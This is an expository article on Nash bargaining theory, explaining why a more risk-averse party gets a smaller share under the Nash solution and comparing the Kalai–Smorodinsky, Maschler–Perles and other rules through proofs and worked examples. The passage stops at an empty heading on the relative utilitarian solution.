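# Risk aversion as a disadvantage in Nash bargaining

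## What is a bargaining problem, and when is one party more risk averse than another?

In a bargaining problem, two parties can both gain from an agreement but want different ones. For example, two people may be offered $100 to share, on the condition that neither gets anything unless they agree on how to divide it. Wage talks between an employer and a union have the same structure, as does trade between two states. Both are among the cases Nash (1950) had in mind in *The Bargaining Problem*, where he proposed a rule that selects one agreement in every such problem. Economists call that agreement the Nash solution.

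Under this rule, replacing one of the two parties with someone more risk averse, meaning more reluctant to gamble, usually shrinks that party's share. Many people find this odd, since the $100 is certain and nobody proposes to gamble with it. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, trace the first formal statements of the result to a 1979 work by Alvin Roth and a 1981 paper by Richard Kihlstrom, Roth and David Schmeidler. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, count it among the most quoted results in the field. How significant the result is depends on what information the rule uses and on exactly what "more risk averse" means.

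### From dollars to utilities

Nash's rule operates on utilities, in the sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the word in the 1940s. Nash explains the idea with a Mr. Smith who may get a Buick, a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. Suppose Smith can rank all such prospects consistently, his ranking has no sudden jumps, and he doesn't mind if someone swaps one prize in a lottery for another that he likes equally well. Then there is a function u that gives every prospect a number, with higher numbers for the prospects he prefers, and with one further property:

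u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Utilities therefore represent which gambles Smith would take as well as how Smith ranks the prizes. If u represents Smith's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature.

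To turn a negotiation into a bargaining problem, one lists every physically possible agreement, works out what happens if the talks fail, and finds each party's utility function. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes the final step as a move into "payoff space", where a pair of utilities, one per party, replaces each agreement. These pairs form the feasible set S, and the pair that results from failure is the disagreement point d. Either party can bring about d alone by walking away, but reaching any other point in S takes both.

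The feasible set is convex (it has no dents) because the parties can agree to toss a coin between any two agreements, and the utilities of the toss lie halfway between those of the two agreements. The theory also assumes that utilities are bounded and that at least one agreement is better for both parties than disagreement.

In the $100 example, the first person gets a fraction y of the sum and the other gets 1 − y. If both have utility equal to their fraction, S is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and d is (0, 0). If the first person's utility is √y instead, the even split moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.71, 0.5) and the outer edge of the triangle bows outwards, although the possible divisions of the money are the same.

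Once S and d are specified, the dollar amounts no longer matter. Two negotiations with the same S and d count as the same problem and get the same answer, however different they are physically. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this.

### Nash's axioms and the product formula

In the standard modern version, Nash's rule follows from four requirements, or axioms:

- Pareto optimality: no other feasible agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other.
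- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the two parties trade places, both get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility leaves the chosen agreement unchanged.
- Contraction independence, which Nash's followers often call independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, it remains the choice.

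Nash himself numbered only three conditions on the solution, since he had already built scale invariance into his utilities. Exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than disagreement, it selects the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

the product of the two parties' gains.

The proof starts by setting each party's utility to zero at disagreement and choosing units so that the point in S with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). No point of S can then lie above the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If one did, convexity would put the whole segment between it and (1, 1) inside S, and the product would exceed 1 somewhere on that segment. So S fits inside a larger, symmetric region that has this line as its outer edge. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make (1, 1) the solution for the larger region. Since S also contains (1, 1), contraction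 independence makes it the solution for S, and scale invariance carries the answer back to the original units. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the result still holds if Pareto optimality is replaced by an axiom of individual rationality, under which both parties gain over disagreement.

When both utilities are linear in money, the solution is the y that maximizes y(1 − y). This is one half, so each person gets $50.

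Nash's own example is less trivial. Bill and Jack can barter a handful of possessions but have no money. With the utilities Nash assigned to each object, the product of their gains is largest when Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. This doesn't mean Bill does better, because their utilities are on separate scales that the theory doesn't compare. If all of Jack's utilities were multiplied by ten, his gain would become 50, but the product for every possible trade would also go up tenfold, so the same trade would still have the largest product.

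Nash offered the formula mainly as an account of what each side should expect, assuming that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed of each other's tastes. Kıbrıs explains that others treat such rules as advice that an arbitrator might give. A smaller share for the more risk-averse party can therefore be read as a forecast or as a recommendation, and evidence against one need not count against the other.

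### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Contraction independence is the most criticized of the four axioms. The options removed may include those that gave a party reason to hope for more, and it isn't obvious that losing them should make no difference. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces it with a monotonicity axiom, under which a party should not end up with less when the feasible set grows and the other party's best possible utility stays the same. Together with the other three axioms, this again singles out one rule, which selects the efficient agreement at which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have without leaving the other worse off than at disagreement.

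The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give Bill and Jack different gains. With the same utilities, and with lotteries over trades allowed, Bill could gain at most 18 and Jack at most 8.5. Nash's trade gives Bill 67% of his maximum and Jack 59% of his. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 62% of his maximum. It uses the same trade, except that a lottery gives Jack about a 14% chance of keeping the knife. This lowers Bill's gain to 11.2 and raises Jack's to 5.3.

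### What scale invariance leaves in

Both rules satisfy scale invariance, so the agreement doesn't depend on the zero or unit of either party's utility, but it can still depend on the curvature. With linear utility, the second $50 adds as much as the first. With √y, the first $50 adds 0.71 and the second only 0.29, and no choice of a and b in a·u + b changes the ratio between them. In von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, this curvature determines a person's choices among gambles, though whether it reflects only caution is a separate and contested question. So attitudes to risk affect the shape of S, and through it the agreement, even if every available option is certain.

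A rule that also ignored curvature would have to satisfy a stronger axiom, ordinal invariance, under which any relabelling of utilities that preserves each party's ranking leaves the agreement unchanged. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that this axiom is too strong. As Kıbrıs reports the result, with two parties and infinitely many possible agreements, the only rules that satisfy it are those that make one party a dictator and the one that always picks disagreement. An arbitrator who looks at the dollars can order an equal split and ignore attitudes to risk, but the dollars are not part of S and d. A rule that uses only utility pairs, and that neither makes one party a dictator nor always picks disagreement, must therefore respond to curvature, though the result doesn't determine in which direction.

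Scale invariance is usually justified on the grounds that u and 10u describe the same preferences, so it shouldn't matter which one the analyst writes down. But the axiom also applies when the stakes themselves change, which this argument doesn't cover. In an example from Volij and Winter, two people divide 50 poker chips, each worth one cent to either of them. The value of a chip then rises to two cents for the second person only. If preferences are linear in money, this change only stretches one axis of the problem, so the axiom requires the same division of chips.

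### Comparing two people's caution

Suppose two people who could be the first bargainer are each offered a fair coin flip for the whole $100. One has utility y and the other √y, where y is the fraction of the $100 received. The flip has an expected utility of one half for both. The first person gets the same utility from a sure $50, while the second gets it from a sure $25, because √(1/4) is one half. Economists call the sure amount that a person finds as good as a gamble its certainty equivalent. The gap between the gamble's average payout and its certainty equivalent, $25 for the second person, is the risk premium, one of the measures that Pratt (1964) developed in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*.

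A single coin flip generally isn't enough to determine which of two people is more risk averse. The standard definition covers every gamble and has three forms. In what follows, v is the bolder person's utility function and u is the more cautious person's.

1. u is an increasing concave transformation of v, that is, u = φ(v), where φ rises but never gets steeper. In the example φ is the square root.
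2. The Arrow–Pratt coefficient of risk aversion, −u″/u′, is at least as high for u as for v at every amount. For √y it is 1/(2y), and for y it is zero.
3. For every gamble, the certainty equivalent under u is no higher than under v.

Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, gives a compact proof that these are equivalent. Differentiating u = φ(v) twice yields

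−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ − (φ″/φ′)·v′,

and since φ″ is never positive, the last term can only raise the coefficient, which takes one from the first form to the second. The third form follows from Jensen's inequality: the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. If c_u and c_v are the two certainty equivalents of some gamble, then u(c_u) is the average of φ(v), which is at most φ of the average of v, which is u(c_v). Hence c_u cannot exceed c_v.

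The coefficient divides by u′ because the second derivative alone, though it seems the natural measure of curvature, changes with the scale of u, as Crawford remarks. Multiplying u by ten doesn't change the person's behaviour, but it multiplies u″ by ten. It also multiplies u′ by ten, so the ratio stays the same.

Many pairs of people cannot be ranked this way. If one person is more averse to risk over small amounts and the other is more averse to risk over large amounts, neither is the more risk averse by this definition.

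The definition also requires that the two people rank all sure outcomes the same way. The first form guarantees this, because an increasing φ preserves every ranking. The requirement always holds for money, since everyone prefers more, but it may fail for Bill's and Jack's possessions. A person who turns down a gamble on the whip may simply not want a whip, and his low certainty equivalent would then reflect his tastes rather than his aversion to risk. So, strictly, the comparison is between two people who might take the same side in a bargain. The two bargainers themselves want opposite agreements, so it makes sense to call one more risk averse than the other only in special cases like the division of money, where each cares only about the size of his own share.

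### Probability equivalents

A certainty equivalent converts a gamble into a sure amount, and a probability equivalent does the reverse. The probability equivalent of a sure share of the $100 is the chance of getting all of it, with nothing otherwise, that a person finds exactly as good as the share. For the person with utility √y, the probability equivalent is 50% for a quarter of the sum and 71% for half. For the person with linear utility, it is 25% for a quarter and 50% for half.

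Because of scale invariance, we can set a party's utility to 0 at disagreement and 1 at its best outcome. A gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p, and disagreement otherwise, then has utility p·1 + (1 − p)·0 = p. The utility of any agreement is therefore its probability equivalent, the p at which the party is indifferent between the agreement and the gamble. On this scale, Nash's rule maximises the product of the two parties' probability equivalents, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule makes them equal and as high as possible.

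Rausser and Simon show that a strictly more risk-averse person has the higher probability equivalent for every share between nothing and everything, just as √y lies above y for y between 0 and 1. The converse is false, because probability equivalents are based only on comparisons of sure shares with gambles between the best outcome and disagreement. A person can have a higher probability equivalent than someone else for every such share and still accept a gamble involving a middling share that the other would refuse.

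## Why does the more cautious party get less under Nash's solution?

Nash's solution depends on what fraction of its probability equivalent one party loses by giving up some money, and what fraction the other gains by receiving it. The scale of each party's numbers has no effect, so a cautious person's having higher probability equivalents than a bold one doesn't by itself determine who gets less.

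In the $100 example, let one person be risk-neutral, with utility equal to the fraction received, and the other cautious, with utility √y for a fraction y. If they
start from an even split and $16.67 moves to the risk-neutral person, his probability equivalent rises by a third, from 50% to 67%. The cautious person's falls by less than a fifth, from 71% to 58%. The product rises from 0.354 to 0.385, so the even split can't be the Nash solution. Between two risk-neutral people, the same transfer would raise one probability equivalent by a third and lower the other by a third, and the product would fall from 0.25 to 0.22.

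### How much caution costs

Suppose more generally that the cautious party has utility y^a, where a lies between 0 and 1 and a lower a means more caution. Against a risk-neutral opponent, Nash's rule maximises

y^a · (1 − y).

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives a/y = 1/(1 − y), and so

y = a/(1 + a).

The table below shows the resulting amounts and each person's certainty equivalent for a fair coin flip between $100 and nothing. The last two rows use a differently shaped utility function.

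| Utility function | Sure amount as good as the coin flip | Amount under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| y | $50 | $50 |
| y^(1/2) | $25 | $33.33 |
| y^(1/4) | $6.25 | $20 |
| 1 − e^(−2y) | $28.31 | $39.60 |
| 1 − e^(−2.44y) | $25 | about $38 |

These amounts can be arbitrarily close to zero. Someone with a = 0.01 gets 99 cents, because almost any positive sum is nearly as good to him as the whole $100.

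In this family, only the parties' relative caution affects the split. If the opponent has utility (1 − y)^b, the first party's share becomes a/(a + b). Two people with square-root utility therefore get $50 each. Someone with square-root utility gets $66.67 against an opponent whose exponent is 1/4, twice what he would get against a risk-neutral opponent.

The fourth row comes from maximising (1 − e^(−2y))(1 − y), which gives e^(2y) = 3 − 2y and a share of about 0.396. The last row uses an exponent chosen so that this person, like the one with square-root utility, finds the coin flip exactly as good as a sure $25. The two are equally cautious about that gamble, but compared with a risk-neutral bargainer, the person with square-root utility loses almost $17 and the other loses about $12. The size of the loss depends on the whole shape of the utility curve, so it can't be determined from a single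 gamble.

### The theorem

Suppose no efficient agreement in a bargaining problem involves a lottery. If one party is replaced by someone who is more risk averse but ranks the sure agreements in the same way, the Nash solution gives the opponent at least as much utility as before. This assumes that the possible agreements, the outcome if talks fail, and the opponent's utility function all stay the same. The general result gives only the direction of the change, not its size.

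The most exact formulation is in terms of utility pairs. de Koster, Peters and colleagues (1983), in *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions*, take a feasible set S and disagreement point d and replace the second party's utility s₂ by φ(s₂) at every point, where φ is increasing and concave. If S′ and d′ are the result, and f₁ is the utility that a bargaining rule f gives the first party, the requirement is

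f₁(S′, d′) ≥ f₁(S, d),

together with the same condition when the parties trade roles. They call this property risk sensitivity, and credit Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler with the proof that Nash's rule has it.

The result is stated in terms of the opponent's utility because the cautious party's own utility doesn't show what that party loses. Greater caution changes the function that measures it. In the first example, the risk-neutral bargainer gets $50 and has a utility of 0.5, while the successor with square-root utility has a higher utility, 0.58, despite getting only $33.33. The opponent's utility function stays the same, so the opponent's utilities in the two cases can be compared.

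The restriction to sure agreements is needed because applying φ to lotteries would misdescribe the more cautious successor's preferences. If a point of S stands for a coin toss between two agreements, its utility for the bolder party is the average of two numbers. The successor values that toss at the average of the two transformed numbers, which is generally lower than the transformed average. Dividing money raises no such difficulty when both utility functions are concave, because neither party prefers a coin toss between two divisions to the division halfway between them. But Bill and Jack are bartering indivisible possessions, so lotteries over trades make up part of the outer edge of S, and the theorem in this form doesn't apply. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) describes the earlier results as covering the distribution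 of commodities and other riskless outcomes, and goes on to cases with risky outcomes, where the conclusion can fail.

The result predates the 1981 paper. Peters (1992), in *Risk properties*, notes that Yakar Kannai observed it in 1977 for the two-person Nash solution. Kannai's paper was mainly about how to construct concave utility functions. In the form of the result that is now most familiar, two people split a sum and the more risk-averse one gets less than half. Grech and Tejada (2018), in *Divide the dollar and conquer more*, attribute this form to Roth's 1979 book on Nash's theory, *Axiomatic Models of Bargaining*.

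### Equal boldness at the agreement

The proof needs only elementary calculus when the utility functions are smooth. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, give it for the division of a dollar. Let v be the utility function of the original, bolder party and w that of the opponent, with both set to zero at disagreement. If the first party's share is y, Nash's rule maximises v(y)·w(1 − y). The logarithm of the product has its maximum at the same place, and setting its derivative to zero gives

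v′(y)/v(y) = w′(1 − y)/w(1 − y).

Each side of this equation is one party's marginal utility divided by its utility gain over disagreement, a ratio called the party's boldness. When the parties are dividing $100, boldness is roughly the percentage by which one more dollar would increase a party's utility gain. A risk-neutral person with $50 has a boldness of 2, because a fifty-first dollar would add 2% to his gain.

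The Nash solution is the only division at which the two parties are equally bold. As the first party's share y rises, that party's gain grows and, by concavity, its marginal utility stays the same or falls, so its boldness falls. The opponent's share shrinks at the same time, so the opponent's boldness rises, and the two curves can cross only once.

### Why a concave transformation lowers boldness

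Now put a more cautious person in the first party's place, with utility u = φ(v). Setting φ(0) to 0 keeps disagreement at zero. By the chain rule the newcomer's boldness is

u′/u = φ′(v)·v′/φ(v) = [φ′(v)·v/φ(v)] · v′/v.

This is the old boldness multiplied by the factor in square brackets. The rest of the proof shows that this factor is never above 1.

Picture the graph of φ, which starts at the origin and never gets steeper. The straight line from the origin to a point on the graph has slope φ(v)/v, which is the average steepness of the curve up to that point. The steepness at the point itself, φ′(v), cannot exceed the average, because the curve was at least that steep all the way up. Hence φ′(v) ≤ φ(v)/v, or equivalently

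φ′(v)·v ≤ φ(v).

So the newcomer is no bolder than the predecessor at any given share. At the old agreement, the opponent's boldness is unchanged, and the newcomer's is the same as the predecessor's or lower. If it is lower, a small transfer to the opponent raises the opponent's gain by a larger percentage than it reduces the newcomer's, so the product rises and the new crossing point must lie at a smaller y. If it is the same, the agreement doesn't change. Either way, the opponent does at least as well as before.

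In the power family, the factor is the exponent a. The square root halves a risk-neutral person's boldness at every share, and the fourth root quarters it. Boldness is therefore a/y, which gives the equation a/y = 1/(1 − y) from the first example.

The calculus version assumes that the functions have derivatives, but the theorem doesn't depend on this. De Koster and colleagues prove it from the axioms alone, without using the product formula.

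### Which gambles count

The proof needs only part of what it assumes about φ. The inequality φ′(v)·v ≤ φ(v) has to hold only at the old agreement, and the argument for it uses only the part of the curve between disagreement and that point. Rausser and Simon use this to prove a sharper theorem, that the opponent gains if the newcomer is more averse than the predecessor to risks among outcomes no better than the old agreement.

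Two risk-averse people can value the same coin flip equally and still get different shares under Nash's rule. For example, one person might value each of the first 25 dollars twice as much as each later dollar, while another values each of the first 50 dollars twice as much as each later one. Both would accept a sure $37.50 in place of a coin flip for the whole $100. Against a risk-neutral opponent, Nash's rule gives the first person $37.50 and the second $50, which is what a risk-neutral person would get. The second person is risk averse only about gambles with prizes above $50, and those gambles don't affect the agreement.

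By the theorem, a party never gains from becoming more cautious, though he doesn't always lose. He does lose if his boldness at the old agreement strictly falls, which happens whenever φ is strictly concave, as with the square root.

### Fear of ruin

The inverse of boldness, u/u′, is called the fear of ruin. Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz introduced the ratio and named it in *Power and Taxes* (Kurz and Aumann, 1977), a theory of taxation by majority vote in which each citizen keeps a basic right that prevents the majority from simply taking his income. Foncel and Treich (2005), in *Fear of Ruin*, credit them with noticing that the Nash solution makes the ratio equal for the two parties.

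Foncel and Treich explain the ratio through insurance. Suppose a person has wealth w and a small probability p of losing all of it. Full insurance is worth a premium z to him, where

u(w − z) = (1 − p)·u(w),

with u(0) set to zero. For small p, the premium is approximately

z ≈ p · u(w)/u′(w).

The fear of ruin is the amount, in dollars per unit of probability, that a person will pay to remove a small chance of losing everything. A risk-neutral person will pay 50 cents to insure a $50 stake against a 1% chance of losing it. Someone with square-root utility will pay about a dollar, and someone with utility y^(1/4) will pay about two.

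Foncel and Treich point out that a risk-averse person's ratio of utility to marginal utility rises with wealth, because a richer person has more to lose and each dollar spent on the premium matters less to him. Moving money from the party who would pay the higher premium to the other party therefore brings the two premiums closer together, and they are equal at the Nash solution. When $100 is split between a party with square-root utility and a risk-neutral opponent, the risk-averse party gets $33.33 and the opponent gets $66.67. Each would then pay about 67 cents to remove a 1% chance of losing its share.

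This also explains why the Arrow–Pratt coefficient at the agreement is a poor guide to who gets less. It measures aversion to small gambles around a person's current position, but the relevant risk is a small chance of losing everything. At an even split, the coefficient is 1 for a person with square-root utility and 2 for a person with the exponential utility 1 − e^(−2y), so the second person is twice as averse to small gambles there. Yet he would pay only about 86 cents to insure his $50 against a 1% chance of losing it all, while the first would pay about a dollar, and he would get more than the first when bargaining with a risk-neutral opponent.

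A person who is more risk averse in the standard sense has at least as much fear of ruin at every level of wealth. Foncel and Treich show that the converse is false. More fear of ruin at every level requires only that φ(v)/v never rises as v increases, and φ can meet this condition even if it bends upwards near the top of its range. When two people divide a sum of money, the disadvantage under Nash's rule therefore also applies to some people who aren't more risk averse, in the standard sense, than the bargainers they replace.

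The same ratio matters in other settings where failure leaves a person with nothing, though a higher ratio doesn't always make that person less likely to win. In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid, Foncel and Treich find that the price rises if all the bidders have more fear of ruin. They also consider a model of armed conflict in which two parties divide their resources between weapons and production, and the winner takes a prize. In that model, the party with more fear of ruin spends more on weapons and, if both parties' remaining resources contribute equally to the prize, is more likely to win. In bargaining, by contrast, a party can protect itself against ending up with nothing only by accepting a worse agreement.

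### Two people dividing one sum

The theorem compares two people who might occupy the same bargaining position, but it can also be used to compare two opponents. Suppose two people with the same utility function v are dividing a sum of money, and both get nothing if they disagree. The problem is symmetric, so each receives half. Now replace one of them with a more risk-averse person, whose utility is φ(v). By the theorem, the opponent's share cannot fall, so the new person gets at most half. The more risk-averse of two people dividing a sum of money therefore never gets the larger share.

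The corollary does not apply to two utility functions that the standard definition cannot rank by risk aversion, but comparing boldness still determines the split. The square-root and exponential functions are such a pair, since the first is more risk averse below $25 and the second above it. When two people with these utilities bargain, their boldness is equal when the one with square-root utility has about $47 and the other has about $53. The person with exponential utility gets more, even though that person is more averse to small gambles at these amounts.

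Osborne and Rubinstein apply the same result to a sale. A seller owns an object that is worthless to her, and a buyer values it at, say, $100. Agreeing on a price is formally the same as dividing $100, where the seller gets the price and the buyer gets the rest. If both are risk neutral, the price under Nash's rule is $50. It rises to $66.67 if only the buyer is risk averse, with square-root utility over what he saves, and falls to $33.33 if only the seller is, with square-root utility over the price.

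### Several goods

When the parties divide more than one good, there may be no single "share" that gets smaller. A party can end up with most of one good and none of another, and the theory does not convert the two into a common quantity. The theorem still applies because it concerns the opponent's utility, and S may come from any list of sure agreements as long as S remains a proper bargaining set.

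It also implies that the more cautious newcomer gets an outcome that he and his predecessor both rank no higher than what the predecessor got. An increasing φ leaves the ranking of sure agreements unchanged, so the same agreements are efficient before and after the replacement. If the opponent does better at one efficient agreement than at another, the first party must do worse there, because otherwise the other agreement would not be efficient. Peters describes this result as a kind of envy. He finds it intuitive that a more risk-averse player would envy the person he replaced, but thinks it surprising that bargaining solutions "almost generically" confirm it.

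Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a cask of wine and a sack of flour. Both goods can be split, and neither person gets anything if they disagree. Ann gets 2 units of utility from all the wine and 1 from all the flour, and proportionally less from smaller amounts. For Ben, these values are reversed. If both are risk neutral, Nash's solution gives Ann the wine and Ben the flour, for a utility of 2 each.

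Now Cara takes Ann's place. She ranks every combination of wine and flour as Ann does, but her utility is the fourth root of Ann's. If she keeps a fraction x of the wine and Ben gets all the flour, the rule maximises (2x)^(1/4)·(3 − x), which gives x = 0.6. Ben now gets the flour and 40% of the wine, which raises his utility from 2 to 2.4. Like Ann, Cara gets no flour, but she gets less wine than Ann did, so she is worse off by the ranking they share.

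If Cara's utility had been only the square root of Ann's, she would have kept the whole cask. She cares more about wine than Ben does, so giving some up would lower her utility, measured on Ann's scale, by twice as much as it would raise his. Taking the square root halves her boldness, which exactly cancels that advantage but doesn't reverse it.

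## Do Kalai–Smorodinsky and other rules also give the cautious party less?

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, as under Nash's, a party who becomes more cautious never gains and usually loses. But this doesn't hold for some other rules with respectable axioms. The relative utilitarian solution, for example, scales each party's utility from 0 at disagreement to 1 at the party's best outcome and maximises the sum. It sometimes gives a party more because that party is more cautious.

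### Equal fractions at a smaller share

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule makes the two parties' probability equivalents equal. At an even split of $100, a risk-neutral person's is 50% and that of someone with square-root utility is 71%, so the rule moves money to the risk-neutral person until

√y = 1 − y,

which happens at y = 0.382. The cautious person gets $38.20, and each has about 62% of the largest possible gain.

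The general proof is short. Let v be the original party's utility on the scale from 0 to 1, w the opponent's, and φ(v) that of a more cautious newcomer. Because of the scaling, φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. A concave curve never lies below the straight line between two of its points, so

φ(v) ≥ v for every v between 0 and 1.

At the old agreement v equals w, so the newcomer's fraction there is at least as large as the opponent's. If it is larger, the rule must equalise the two, and the only efficient way to do so is to choose an agreement the opponent likes better. The opponent therefore never loses. Rausser and Simon, whose proof also compares the heights of the two curves, identify this result as the second theorem in the 1981 paper by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler. Like the theorem about Nash's rule, it concerns agreements without a lottery.

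The proof uses φ at a single point. The newcomer does worse than the predecessor exactly when the newcomer's probability equivalent for the old agreement is higher. His attitude to all other gambles does not affect the direction of the change. Under Nash's rule, both the height and the slope of the curve at the old agreement matter.

### Which of the two rules costs more?

The table shows how much of $100 each person would get when bargaining with a risk-neutral opponent. Dev and Eva are from the previous section. Dev values each of the first $25 twice as much as each dollar after that, and Eva does the same with the first $50.

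| Utility function | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| y | $50 | $50 |
| y^(1/2) | $33.33 | $38.20 |
| y^(1/4) | $20 | $27.55 |
| 1 − e^(−2y) | $39.60 | $38.21 |
| Dev's | $37.50 | $44.44 |
| Eva's | $50 | $42.86 |

Whether the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the cautious party more depends on that party's utility function. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives more to anyone with utility y^a, for a between 0 and 1, but less to Eva and to the person with exponential utility. The two rules also rank Dev's and Eva's shares in opposite orders.

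Boldness at the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement explains the difference. The people with square-root and exponential utility both get about $38.20 there, because they have almost the same probability equivalent for that amount. One more dollar would raise the utility gain of the person with square-root utility by 1.3%, that of the person with exponential utility by 1.7%, and that of the opponent, who has $61.80, by 1.6%. Nash's rule gives the bolder bargainer more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does, so the person with square-root utility gets less under Nash's rule and the person with exponential utility gets more.

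The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are both scale invariant, so scale invariance can't explain why a person with square-root utility gets less under Nash's rule. Peters (2021), in *Risk aversion for losses and the Nash bargaining solution*, lists the axiom, under the name of covariance, in the standard characterisations of both rules. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates the two agreements correctly but attributes the smaller share under Nash's rule to scale invariance, which he holds that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives up. His heading describes one axiom as punishing risk aversion and another as protecting it, but a risk-averse person still gets well under the risk-neutral share of $50 with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule: $38.20 with square-root utility, and $3.34 with utility y^0.01, compared with 99 cents under Nash's rule in the latter case.

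### The Maschler–Perles solution

Michael Maschler and Micha Perles proposed a rule meant to ensure that both parties do at least as well when they settle two independent problems together as when they settle them separately. It uses neither products of gains nor fractions of the best outcome.

For the division of $100, the rule works as follows. Start from the division that gives the first party nothing and transfer money to it in tiny steps until it has everything. Each step raises the first party's utility a little and lowers the opponent's a little. Multiply the two changes, ignoring the minus sign, and take the square root to get the length of the step, which is proportional to

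√(u′(y) · w′(1 − y)).

The solution is the division that splits the total length in half. Changing the unit of either utility multiplies every step by the same factor, so the halfway point does not move.

The Maschler–Perles solution is also risk sensitive. Replacing the first party with a more cautious person whose utility is φ(v) multiplies the length of each step by √φ′(v). Since φ never gets steeper, this factor never rises as the person's share grows. At least as large a fraction of the total length therefore lies at small shares as before, so the halfway point moves down or stays where it is. Against a risk-neutral opponent, a person with square-root utility gets $39.69 and one with utility 1 − e^(−2y) gets $37.99.

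### Which axioms are enough?

de Koster and colleagues showed that four axioms guarantee risk sensitivity in two-party problems: individual rationality, Pareto optimality, scale invariance and contraction independence. Symmetry isn't among them. The proof is by contradiction, and it is easiest to follow with amounts of money.

Suppose a rule satisfies the four axioms, gives a bold person $40 out of $100, and gives a more cautious successor $60.

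1. By scale invariance, we can set both people's utility to 0 at disagreement and choose the successor's unit so that the two get the same utility from $60. The successor's utility is a concave transformation of the predecessor's, so it is then at least as high as the predecessor's for every amount below $60.
2. Now construct a smaller bargaining problem, D. It contains disagreement, the utility pairs that the predecessor and the opponent get from divisions leaving the predecessor between $40 and $60, and all lotteries among these.
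3. D lies inside the predecessor's feasible set. It also lies inside the successor's, provided that parties may throw utility away, because the successor values each of these divisions at least as highly as the predecessor does. This proviso is harmless, since an efficient rule that satisfies contraction independence makes the same choice with or without it.
4. The rule chooses the $40 division from the predecessor's feasible set. That point is in D, so by contraction independence the rule must choose it from D as well.
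5. The rule chooses the $60 division from the successor's feasible set. The successor and the predecessor have the same utility there, so this point is also in D, and the rule must choose it from D too.

No rule can choose two different points from one problem, so a rule that satisfies the axioms cannot give the successor more.

De Koster and colleagues also identify all the rules that the theorem covers. Apart from two extreme rules that favour one party as far as individual rationality allows, they are the weighted versions of Nash's rule, which maximise

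(u₁ − d₁)^t · (u₂ − d₂)^(1−t)

for some t between 0 and 1. Economists often read t as the first party's bargaining power. The theorem therefore implies that caution is a disadvantage to strong and weak bargainers alike. With t = 2/3, a risk-neutral person gets $66.67 from a risk-neutral opponent, while a person with square-root utility gets $50. Anyone who observed only the even split couldn't tell whether it came from two equally strong risk-neutral bargainers or from a strong but cautious bargainer facing a weaker, risk-neutral one.

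The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates contraction independence, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But de Koster and colleagues report a remark by Ehud Kalai that the same idea works with a weaker condition. This condition requires that the first party not end up with less when the feasible set loses only agreements that are worse for the first party and better for the second than the chosen one, and gains only agreements that are better for the first and worse for the second. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule meets the condition because such a change can't lower the first party's best possible utility or raise the second's. Together with efficiency, individual rationality, scale invariance and indifference to whether parties may throw utility away, the condition is enough for risk sensitivity.

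### Risk sensitivity and scale invariance

In the other direction, any efficient rule that is risk sensitive must be scale invariant, a result de Koster and colleagues credit to Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler.

This is because a straight line counts as concave, so replacing a party's utility u by 2u is an increasing concave transformation, and so is changing 2u back to u. Under risk sensitivity, the opponent can't lose from either change, so the opponent's utility must stay the same. Only one efficient utility pair gives the opponent that amount, so the party's own outcome can't change either.

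The egalitarian solution, which maximises the smaller of the two parties' utility gains, is not scale invariant. If both people's utility equals their share, each gets $50. If an analyst instead writes the first person's utility from a share y as y/2, the rule equalises y/2 and 1 − y, and the first person gets $66.67. The opponent loses $16.67 although nobody's preferences have changed. Since y/2 is a concave transformation of y, the opponent's loss also violates risk sensitivity.

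Scale invariance does not guarantee risk sensitivity, however. Hans Peters and Stef Tijs had conjectured that it would if the rule was also continuous, meaning that small changes in the problem never make the agreement jump. De Koster and colleagues refuted this with a rule that is efficient, individually rational, scale invariant and continuous but not risk sensitive.

Their rule scales both utilities from 0 to 1 and finds the highest level r that both parties can reach together. If r is at least some threshold, the rule picks the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement. Below the threshold, it gives the first party more than r, with a larger bonus the lower r is. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the first party's utility is 1.2 − r whenever r is below it. When two risk-neutral people divide $100, r is 0.5, so the first party gets $70. If the second person is instead more cautious, and values $40 as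 much as a 60% chance of the whole $100, r rises to 0.6. The bonus disappears and the first party gets $60, which is $10 less than against the risk-neutral opponent.

This contrived rule serves only to refute the conjecture. The relative utilitarian solution is a more serious exception, because its axioms have some appeal of their own.

### The relative utilitarian solution

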